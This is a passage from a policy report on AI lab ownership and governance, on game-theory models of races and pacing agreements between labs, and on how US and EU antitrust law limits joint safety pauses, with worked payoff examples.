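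Few shareholders could start such a case. SpaceX requires anyone suing on the company's behalf to hold 3% of its shares, alone or in a group, a stake worth about $53 billion at the expected offer price. The equivalent threshold for enforcing Anthropic's public benefit duty is $2 million. SpaceX's bylaws also rule out class actions and jury trials. Anyone who wants a shareholder vote on a proposal, such as a call to join a safety agreement, must have held 3% for six months and must solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold about 18% of the votes, so the proposer would have to solicit Musk.

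These rules make SpaceX legally freer than Meta to accept a costly agreement, and equally free to abandon it. A federal court upheld a similar 3% threshold at another Texas company, but the rules may not last. SpaceX expects challenges to the limits on shareholder proposals, and a Bloomberg column in Newsday, *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), predicts that the Democrats' victory in the state will weaken the technology executives who favor such rules.

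In early 2025, Meta considered following Musk in moving its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. *DEXIT*, a 2026 overview of departures from Delaware by the law firm Husch Blackwell, still describes the move as only reportedly under consideration. A 2025 Delaware law made it easier for companies to protect deals with controlling shareholders from lawsuits, and the state's supreme court upheld it in February 2026, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. A safety agreement would rarely depend on that law, because the founder would not be the other party. Microsoft is a Washington State corporation, and its directors must act in good faith in what they reasonably believe to be the company's best interests.

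### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London lab, in 2014, and the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a confidential agreement gave this board control over any artificial general intelligence the lab might build. Google never announced the board's members.

The founders then negotiated for years for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one idea was a form used by nonprofit groups, because the founders thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that spring. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of both.

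DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the lab to Google. Afterward Google owned the lab and paid for its research, so the lab needed Google's consent to become independent, and Google would lose control by agreeing. Hassabis gained influence inside Google, but that influence did not give him the right to sign an agreement that Google opposed.

Independence for DeepMind might not have made coordination easier, though. A separate DeepMind could have promised to slow down while Google Brain, funded by the same parent, kept building competing models. Now a promise by Alphabet can cover all of Google's AI research. The failure of the negotiations over independence removed a lab that might have committed early, but it also left one fewer party that would have to agree.

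### xAI's lost public purpose

xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, and with it the stated purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment", with much less public argument. The Future of Life Institute still listed xAI as a benefit corporation in its safety index of July 2025, 14 months later. The same index pointed out that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission. xAI's amendment had already removed that possibility.

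xAI then acquired X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX later absorbed xAI. SpaceX accounts for both deals as transactions between companies under common control. Given Musk's control, benefit status would probably not have stopped either deal, but it would have given a public official grounds to ask what happened to the mission. Any lab that relies on a rival's legal form should insist on advance notice of a change.

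Being absorbed by SpaceX also affects how well xAI could withstand a delay. SpaceX has income from rocket launches and satellite internet as well as AI. But it lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The company expected its June share offering to raise at least $74 billion, which would cover such losses for several years. However, investors supplied that money for growth, including more AI computing power.

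### Stakes in rival labs

Several of these companies own part of a competitor, and so does Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry's chips.

| Investor | Lab | Stake | Votes or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 23% | Cannot appoint directors; gave up a board observer's seat in 2024 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | No votes |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | No votes |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion and $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | The founders can outvote all Class A shares |
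| Amazon and Nvidia | OpenAI | Up to $50 billion and $30 billion, announced in February 2026 | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board |
| Google | SpaceX | Just under 10% bought jointly with Fidelity in 2015; since diluted | A Google executive on the board |

The dollar figures are announced commitments, not current values. None of these investors can make a lab sign a safety agreement. Even Microsoft's votes could at most help remove some of OpenAI's directors.

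The stakes also give their holders little information about safety. Stockholders of a Delaware company can ask to inspect board minutes if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, but this is a slow way to learn about a dangerous training run. Directors learn much more. International Business Times UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* lists the Google executive Donald Harrison among SpaceX's directors. He could hear about a safety problem at xAI early, but his duty of loyalty to SpaceX would normally prevent him from passing confidential details to Google.

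A company may learn more about a rival by renting it chips than by owning its shares. The supplier can see roughly how much computing power the rival uses, which a pacing agreement might limit. Amazon, Google and SpaceX all rent chips to Anthropic, though SpaceX has no reported stake in it. Confidentiality terms would probably have to change before a supplier could report what it saw.

Such a supplier would also have a reason to oppose the agreement. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Axios. That is $15 billion a year, or about 80% of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. A slowdown that covered both companies would therefore hurt Musk's own model business, and it would also reduce his computing revenue if Anthropic needed fewer chips.

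### Is a founder's promise worth more or less?

A controlling founder can commit a company quickly. Musk or Zuckerberg could agree to a joint delay in a phone call, confident that the board would follow and that angry investors could not dismiss him. Microsoft's chief executive would have to persuade directors who answer to its investors. If labs had only days to respond to a dangerous capability, this difference could decide whether they act together.

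The same founder can withdraw just as quickly, and nobody inside the company can stop him. Musk's record is a reason for caution. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. xAI was founded that same month and released its first chatbot in November. Musk did not break a commitment, since the letter made no promise about his own conduct, but the episode shows that a founder's public support for a pause is weak evidence of what his companies will do.

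Founder control probably helps most with short-term agreements whose breach would be easy to see. It is less suitable for a promise that has to hold even if the founder changes their mind or leaves. If Musk sold enough Class B shares, another holder could gain the power to choose most of SpaceX's board. Meta's documents provide for a slower transition. Once Class B shares no longer carry a majority of the votes, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will elect only a third of them each year.

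A pacing agreement signed only by SpaceX could leave Musk free to continue the restricted work at Tesla. SpaceX's charter lets him own companies that compete with it, and SpaceX is already working with Tesla on an AI project called Macrohard. To close that gap, the other labs would need Tesla, or Musk personally, to sign a contract that the labs could enforce themselves. SpaceX's limits on shareholder lawsuits would not apply to a rival suing over a broken contract.

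## What game theory predicts when owners want different things

Governing documents determine who can sign a safety agreement, but not whether that person would want to sign it or keep to it. Economists study such decisions with games, which specify a few players, their choices, and what each player gets from every combination of choices. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Most models of the AI race treat the labs as identical, so applying them to ownership also requires older work on markets and a small worked example.

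### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so more caution means slower progress, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

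When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity and n is the number of teams. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning, which matters more to the team when enmity is high. The cut also makes disaster more likely, but only if that team wins, and with many teams each one expects to lose. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, there is no risk of disaster.

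Enmity is the part of this model most closely related to ownership. A charity that wants AI to benefit everyone should have low enmity, because a rival's safe success serves its purpose almost as well as its own. An investor with shares in both labs has low enmity for financial reasons. A founder who wants to be first may have high enmity. But every team in the model has the same level of enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels only as a possible refinement. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise leaves to future research the case where players would lose different amounts from ruin.

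Profit sharing can reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the race model: the winner donates a fixed share of its prize to good causes, but only if every competitor has signed up. Losers value some of those causes, so they mind losing less. If all firms pledge half the prize and value a donated dollar at 80 cents, effective enmity falls by 44% under the paper's formula. In a two-team race with µ = 1 and e = 1, where each team knows the other's capability, the chance of disaster then falls from 67% to about 45%. Each firm's expected payoff roughly doubles, so even selfish firms would have a reason to sign.

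### From a race to an assurance game

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used a simpler game to ask what would make cooperation rational. Two companies each either cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable investment in safety, or defect. Let p be the probability that a company assigns to its rival cooperating. The company should cooperate if

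p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is its payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone, and d when both defect. Cooperation therefore becomes more likely if trust (p) rises, if mutual cooperation pays better, or if being exploited costs less. It also becomes more likely if exploiting a cautious rival pays less or mutual defection hurts more.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by defecting whatever its rival does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a stag hunt, or assurance game, each prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Askell and colleagues point out that any change in payoffs or trust that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. Turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt is therefore progress, although both companies can still end up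 racing if each fears the other will.

Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They consider this a worst case because they expect other motives to almost always favor responsible development. That seems too optimistic about an owner who also wants to beat rival labs.

Even firms that care only about profit can be in an assurance game if a disaster would ruin them too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a slower, steady rate, g. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms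 cannot sustain pacing, meaning that they keep development in step with safety research. If it is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. This middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so trust matters over a wider range of risks when each firm loses more from its rival's progress. Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about society's losses.

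Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their two-team example, publishing everyone's capabilities raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep reacting to each other. Labs release new models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic for them.

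Suspecting that a rival is reckless can be as harmful as facing a reckless rival. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm suspects that the other might never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms might stop immediately or race until disaster strikes, and when it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. A lab that cannot tell what its rival's owner wants is in a similar position, even if that owner is willing to stop.

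### Profit-seekers competing with owners who have other aims

A mixed oligopoly is a market in which a few firms compete and at least one pursues something other than profit. The standard example is a state-owned company competing with private ones. The effect such a firm has on the public depends partly on how its rivals respond. Suppose two factories pollute in proportion to what they produce, and the owner of one cuts production out of concern for the neighbors. In the simplest textbook model, with a straight-line demand curve and constant costs, the profit-seeking factory makes one more unit for every two that the other cuts, which cancels half the reduction in pollution.

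An AI lab's caution can make speed less necessary for its rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the paper finds that rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to caution, and that this can leave every company better off. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that mission-controlled labs help by committing to caution first, but it requires rivals to believe the commitment.

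In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize, each with a business that has value even without the prize. When one of three similar labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than three times that business, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario, rivals only partly follow a larger slowdown. One lab's restraint therefore reduces risk much less than a rule that binds all three.

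### Cartels and common owners

Cartel theory is useful here because it deals with agreements that no court will enforce. A member keeps its promise if it would gain less by cheating now than it would lose later, when the others retaliate. Let C be its profit per period while everyone cooperates, D its profit in the period when it cheats, and P its profit per period once cooperation has collapsed. The agreement holds if the member values a dollar in the next period at (D − C)/(D − P) dollars today or more.

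Differences between firms usually make agreements harder to reach and sustain. Firms with different costs want different prices, so they struggle to agree on terms. An agreement also lasts only while the member most tempted to cheat keeps to it. That member is often a firm with low costs and spare capacity, which can gain many customers by cheating and could survive a price war. Payments between members can help if the firms can arrange them.

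This result concerns differences in costs, capacity and products, so it does not apply directly to differences in ownership. A lab whose owner dislikes public harm is less tempted to cheat than an ordinary company. But it may also be less able to deter rivals from cheating, because it is reluctant to retaliate by racing.

Common ownership means that the same investors hold shares in competing firms. An investor who owns all of them equally gains nothing when one takes customers from another, so managers who served that investor would compete less aggressively. The theory depends on managers taking their shareholders' other holdings into account, and economists disagree about how far they do so in practice.

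Gan's comparison of racing labs with a joint-profit rule shows the largest effect that could be expected. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they moved at the common pace that maximizes their total value, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. An owner of all three who cared only about money would choose that pace if required to run the labs at the same speed. If the owner could delay by at most a year, the risk would fall only to 47%.

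These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the strength of competition to an assumed level of research. The benefit of delay depends on continued progress in safety research, without which a common owner in Gan's model would not slow down.

### Two labs with different owners

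A simpler game makes it possible to vary the owners. In it, two labs each choose to be Careful or go Fast. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Lab B is Careful | Lab B goes Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is Careful** | Each earns 10; no public harm | A earns 4, B earns 16; harm 12 |
| **Lab A goes Fast** | A earns 16, B earns 4; harm 12 | Each earns 8; harm 16 |

Each lab values an outcome at its own profit minus w times the public harm. The weight w is how much the people who control the lab care about harm that does not reduce their profits. At w = 0 they care only about profit, and at w = 1 they would give up a dollar of profit to prevent a dollar of harm.

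If the rival is Careful, a lab gets 10 by being Careful and 16 − 12w by going Fast, so Careful is better when w is above 0.5. If the rival goes Fast, the lab gets 4 − 12w by being Careful and 8 − 16w by going Fast, so Careful is better only when w is above 1. The threshold is higher because most of the harm will happen anyway. Going Fast adds only 4 to the harm when the rival is Fast, compared with 12 when the rival is Careful.

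A lab with w below 0.5 therefore always chooses Fast. A lab with w between 0.5 and 1 chooses Careful only if it expects its rival to do the same, and a lab with w above 1 always chooses Careful.

No one has measured w for a real lab, and mission statements are weak evidence of it. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with remarks from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favored a pause if every competitor joined. Their remarks would fit a w between 0.5 and 1, but the speakers gave up nothing by making them.

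Suppose both labs have w = 0.7. Each values the outcome at 10 if both are Careful and at −3.2 if both go Fast. Both outcomes are equilibria. A lab that switched to Careful while its rival stayed Fast would do worse, at −4.4. By Askell and colleagues' rule, each lab should be Careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be Careful is more than one in three. At w = 0.55, it would need to be 75% sure.

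If one of the owners instead has w = 0, that owner's lab goes Fast whatever the other lab does. The lab with w = 0.7 then goes Fast too, so its concern for the public prevents no harm. Yet the profit-seeking lab would also prefer both to be Careful, since it would earn 10 instead of 8. It would willingly sign an enforceable agreement to be Careful, but without enforcement it would break the agreement.

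| Weights on harm (w) | What the labs do | Public harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Both go Fast | 16 |
| 0.7 and 0 | Both go Fast | 16 |
| 1.2 and 0 | One is Careful, the other goes Fast | 12 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | Both are Careful, or both go Fast | 0 or 16 |
| 1.2 and 0.7 | Both are Careful | 0 |

Mixed ownership can therefore help or hurt. Two labs with w = 0.95 might still race because each fears the other will, but labs with 1.2 and 0.7, which have the same average, are both certain to be Careful. A mission-controlled lab that is Careful whatever its rival does reassures a rival that is willing to follow. However, two labs with w = 0.6 could cooperate, while labs with 1.2 and 0, which also average 0.6, cannot. The cautious lab then reduces the harm from 16 to 12 but earns only 4, and its rival's profit rises from 8 to 16.

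Repeated play gives the profit-seeking lab a reason to be Careful. Suppose each lab promises to be Careful until the other goes Fast, and to go Fast forever after that. By the cartel formula, a lab with w = 0 keeps its promise if it values a dollar in the next round at 75 cents or more, since (16 − 10)/(16 − 8) = 0.75. The threat is credible from a rival with w = 0.7, which would go Fast after a betrayal, but not from one with w = 1.2, which would still prefer to be Careful. In this respect, a moderately concerned lab may restrain a profit-seeker better than a highly principled one does.

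The threat also deters cheating only if there are likely enough to be later rounds in which to carry it out. If each round has more than a 25% chance of being the last, perhaps because someone wins the race for good, even a perfectly patient lab with w = 0 will cheat. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once.

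### A profit cap and a penalty

Suppose neither owner may keep more than 10, a much tighter version of the limit OpenAI's investors once accepted. Going Fast against a Careful rival now yields 10 − 12w instead of 16 − 12w. The cap removes the extra gain from winning, so any lab that cares about harm at all prefers to be Careful, and a lab with w = 0 is indifferent.

The cap doesn't reduce a lab's fear of falling behind. Against a Fast rival, a lab still compares 4 − 12w with 8 − 16w, because neither profit is high enough for the cap to matter. A lab with w below 1 therefore still goes Fast if it expects its rival to. But the cap does let a lab go Careful with less trust in its rival. At w = 0.7, it needs only a one in eight chance that its rival will be Careful, instead of one in three. A cap of 20 would change nothing, since no outcome pays that much. If only one lab has a cap, a rival with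 w = 0 will still go Fast and the capped lab will do the same.

Where the surplus goes also matters. If the 6 above the cap went to the Careful lab, or to a cause it valued as much as its own profit, that lab would get 10 − 12w against a Fast rival. This is more than 8 − 16w for every w, so both the fear and the temptation would disappear. Bova and colleagues' pledge works similarly, by making the winner poorer and the loser better off.

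A penalty of 7 for going Fast, with no cap, solves the problem more directly. Going Fast against a Careful rival now yields 9 − 12w, less than the 10 from Careful. Going Fast against a Fast rival yields 1 − 16w, less than the 4 − 12w from Careful. Careful is best for every lab, including one with w = 0, so the penalty works even if nobody knows what the owners want.

Any penalty above 6 would do this, or above 4 if the profit cap were also in place. With a penalty of 5 and no cap, one of two labs with w = 0 would choose Careful and the other Fast, because each would prefer Fast only if the other chose Careful. These figures assume that inspectors catch every violation. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to be above 12.

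The obvious penalty for breaking a safety standard is a government fine, but legal liability or lost customers could also work. Hua and Belfield (2021) argue in *AI & Antitrust* that AI companies that fall short of expected standards can suffer severe commercial and reputational damage. However, customers can punish only what they can see, and they can't see most of what happens in training.

### One owner for both labs

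An owner of both labs would earn their combined profit, which is 20 if at least one lab is Careful and 16 if both go Fast. Even an owner with no concern for the public (w = 0) would therefore never run both labs Fast, and an owner with any such concern would make both Careful.

An owner indifferent to harm earns a total of 20 whether both labs are Careful or only one is, but this tie depends on the numbers chosen. If going Fast alone earned 17, the owner would earn 21 by running one lab Fast and the other Careful, and would need a w above about 0.08 to prefer both Careful. Common ownership removes the incentive to take profit from the other lab, but it does not make the owner count harm to outsiders.

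Partial stakes have a weaker effect. Suppose a company runs one lab and owns a share k of its rival's profits. It chooses Careful against a Careful rival if w is above 0.5 × (1 − k), and against a Fast rival if w is above 1 − 2k. A stake of 13.4%, the size of Google's in Anthropic, lowers the first threshold from 0.5 to about 0.43 and the second from 1 to about 0.73. Only the holder's thresholds fall, so Google would become somewhat more willing to be Careful, but Anthropic's thresholds would not change unless the people who control it also held shares in Google.

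## What competition law lets labs agree to

A lab that will slow down only if its rivals do the same needs a promise from them. American competition law, usually called antitrust law, makes that promise legally risky, because companies that agree to hold back their products look much like a cartel. A company that slows down alone runs little legal risk, and so do rivals that only share test methods or warnings.

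### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw many ordinary partnerships, so courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal "per se", chiefly agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A lab could not defend one of these by showing that it did some good.

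A joint pause resembles a limit on output because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products that customers want. Customers would lose by waiting longer for a better model, even if prices stayed the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concludes that a formal agreement to pause risks being treated as per se illegal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if companies have made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the complaint described similar behavior but included no facts suggesting that the companies had agreed on it. Labs that each decide independently to delay a model therefore do not violate Section 1, even if they watch each other closely. But an agreement does not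 have to be written, and courts can infer one from what companies say and do.

Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to a case under a separate law, the Federal Trade Commission Act. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors how it would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. A lab's public offer to slow down if others do has a similar form, although Valassis wanted higher prices and had no safety reason for its offer.

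The Justice Department can prosecute executives for an illegal agreement, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a pause cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, they would lose $120 million, and damages could reach $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from one lab, which would have no right to make the others contribute. A lab with a profitable parent could pay the damages more easily than one that depends on new investment.

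### Why a nonprofit owner or a safety motive is a weak defense

The NCAA, the nonprofit that governs American college sports, limited how many football games its members could sell to television. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down those limits. It confirmed that section 1 covers nonprofits and said that good motives do not make an anticompetitive practice legal.

The Court's decision to apply the rule of reason is more useful to AI labs. The Court applied it because teams in a league must agree on some restrictions to have any games to sell. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that labs could make a similar argument for a pause that an independent auditor triggers using objective tests. But the comparison is strained because a football team needs an opponent, while a lab can sell a chatbot without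 its rivals' help.

OpenAI and Anthropic would have less claim to special treatment than the college association did, because the companies that would sign an agreement are for-profit corporations selling subscriptions, regardless of who appoints their boards. Courts have occasionally been more sympathetic to charities. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a group of leading universities had agreed to award financial aid only according to need, so that they would not compete for the best students by offering larger grants. A federal appeals court held that section 1 applied, but told the trial court to give more weight to the agreement's social benefits, such as places for poorer students.

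*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the harder precedent for a safety agreement to overcome. The society forbade its members to compete on price for contracts, arguing that low bids would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. The best-known argument for a joint slowdown, that competition itself makes AI dangerous, is very similar.

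Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no dealings with the labs. But a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the labs would have to persuade a court that the larger scale of AI risks justifies a different rule. Few company lawyers would want to be the first to make that argument.

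Antitrust law is therefore stricter than corporate law. A board's freedom to put safety ahead of profit protects its directors from shareholder suits, but it gives the company no defense against antitrust suits by customers or the Justice Department.

### Five kinds of cooperation, ranked by risk

The legal risk rises as an agreement takes more decisions about products away from the individual labs.

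| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | What creates the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Low | Dominant firms could design a test that a competitor's product fails |
| Incident reports | Low | A report could reveal prices, customers or release dates |
| Joint testing of unreleased models | Moderate | Each lab learns what its rival is about to sell |
| Common release conditions | Moderate to high | The conditions can keep a product off the market |
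| An agreed pause | High | The labs agree to limit output |

Felstead considers most joint testing and incident reporting unlikely to raise serious concerns, and expects courts to judge it under the rule of reason. Companies can still misuse safety standards against competitors. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an employee of a leading maker of boiler safety devices helped draft an inquiry to a nonprofit standards body, whose reply made a newcomer's device look unsafe. The leading firm used the reply to discourage the newcomer's customers, and the Supreme Court held the standards body liable. AI labs could reduce this risk by publishing their tests and letting smaller developers and outside scientists help write them.

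Access to unreleased models is more sensitive. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems in 2025, they used only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have done so because they feared regulators. An outside evaluator could test both labs' unreleased models and give each lab only the safety findings.

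Shared release conditions differ in how much they restrict competition. If labs adopt the same test but each decides how to respond to a poor result, they still compete on when to release. If they agree not to release any model that fails, the agreement begins to resemble a pause. A narrow condition, such as fixing a known weakness before release, would be easier to defend than a cap on model capability.

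The antitrust risk of a pause also depends on its design. Felstead compares four versions from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. A contract between the developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

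A lab that joins a pause wants its rivals to commit in writing, report failures, accept inspections and face consequences for cheating. These terms would make the pause effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had made an illegal agreement. If a court found the pause illegal, it would refuse to enforce it, so a lab could break its promise without owing damages.

Antitrust law leaves a mission-controlled lab free to slow down first, which favors labs whose owners would do so regardless of what others do. Owners with more moderate concern need to trust their rivals before slowing down, as in the two-lab game described earlier, but the assurances that would build that trust create the legal risk. The law therefore makes it harder for other labs to promise in advance that they will follow.

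### OpenAI's assist clause

OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI and start helping it. Hua and Belfield analyzed this promise under European Union law. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers American labs if they do business in Europe.

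OpenAI's clause is lawful as long as OpenAI adopted it alone. If other labs responded by publishing similar clauses, regulators could treat the exchange of statements as an understanding between the labs. When the European Commission investigated container shipping, it took the preliminary view that companies could break the rules by announcing future price increases in public. Hua and Belfield therefore advise a lab with such a clause not to persuade competitors to adopt it. This advice limits how mission-controlled labs can lead by example, because they should not ask other labs to follow.

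Acting on the clause would carry a separate legal risk. Hua and Belfield find joint research most problematic when both companies could have succeeded alone, the product is close to launch and few other serious competitors remain. The clause applies only when a rival is close to success, so this risk would be greatest at about the time OpenAI is supposed to act.

The EU exempts some research partnerships automatically, but for existing technologies the partners' combined market share generally has to be 25% or less. Two leading labs might exceed that limit. They would then have to show that their cooperation benefited consumers, that a milder restriction could not have achieved the same benefits, and that effective competition would remain.

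Hua and Belfield expect labs to have difficulty proving the benefits of a partnership, because regulators normally assume that competition improves products. The labs would need evidence that, in their case, competition makes AI less safe. Preserving competition also creates a problem, because leaving more rivals outside the partnership makes it easier to justify legally but less effective at slowing the race.

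The lab can carry out the clause most safely by acting alone, for example by moving its researchers from building more capable models to safety work. If it must cooperate with the leader, it should do so early and contribute skills the leader lacks. Felstead reaches a similar conclusion about American law. A lab can stop competing on its own, but it can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and that consent could turn the arrangement into an agreement to restrict output.

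The windfall pledge that Bova and colleagues modeled raises a milder version of the problem. Hua and Belfield warn that an "agreement to agree" among competitors to sign such a pledge could breach Article 101 if companies held back sales to avoid donating. They consider the risk low, especially if companies donate only from profits above a high threshold.

### Legal routes that already exist

Labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they start a joint project. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, reply that it will, or decline to say. Felstead suspects that labs have not used this procedure partly because they fear the department will decline to say, in which case they would have drawn attention to themselves and gained nothing. Even a favorable letter states only the department's present intentions, and customers and state attorneys general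 can still sue. California's attorney general could therefore enforce OpenAI's promises to the state and also sue OpenAI for making an unlawful promise to its rivals.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers firmer protection for research. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify, but a pause would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of the partners' products. It also excludes most restrictions on research that the partners do outside the venture, so a limit on training runs would not qualify either.

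Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the existing law that comes closest to allowing a pause. It lets the president invite companies to make voluntary agreements that serve national defense, and companies that follow the procedure gain a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment and other medical goods during the pandemic. The president must first find a threat to national defense or preparedness, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials could plausibly make those findings about a model that helps people build biological weapons. Making them to justify a general slowdown would be harder, particularly for an administration that sees speed as essential to national security.

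Labs also have a constitutional right to lobby together. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), companies may jointly ask the government for a law even if it would reduce competition. Labs could therefore campaign together for a mandatory pause, but they could not agree among themselves to pause before Congress required it.

### Would government involvement or part-ownership help?

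Informal government support does not give companies immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices pointed out that federal officials had known about the program. The Supreme Court said this would not have protected them even if officials had "winked at" it. An official chairing a meeting between labs might keep the conversation away from prices and release dates, but could not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

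A state government can shelter companies from federal antitrust law if it clearly authorizes their conduct and actively supervises it. An agreement with a state attorney general, like the one OpenAI signed with California, would probably need state legislation behind it to shelter a pacing commitment in this way.

A government stake in a lab would not exempt it from the Sherman Act either. The federal government itself is not liable under the Act, but a private company does not gain that immunity because the government owns 5% of its shares or has a seat on its board. A golden share might help indirectly if the government used its veto to delay a release, since the lab would then be obeying a shareholder's order rather than agreeing with a competitor. If several labs had arranged for the government to issue matching orders, a court might still ask whether those orders carried out an agreement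 among the labs.

In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one company under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Alphabet can therefore slow Google DeepMind and every other AI team it owns without making an agreement under section 1. Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI are far too small for either pair to count as one company. Two labs could take their coordination outside section 1 by merging, but regulators can block mergers that substantially reduce competition.

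Shared investors could make labs less eager to beat each other, but they would risk breaking competition law if they negotiated a slowdown between them. Hua and Belfield warn that a fund with shares and a board vote in several AI companies could breach Article 101 if it used those votes to coordinate the companies. They suggest giving the fund narrow powers or creating a separate fund for each lab. American law also generally prohibits one person from serving as a director of two large competing companies.

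### *Buist v. Anthropic*

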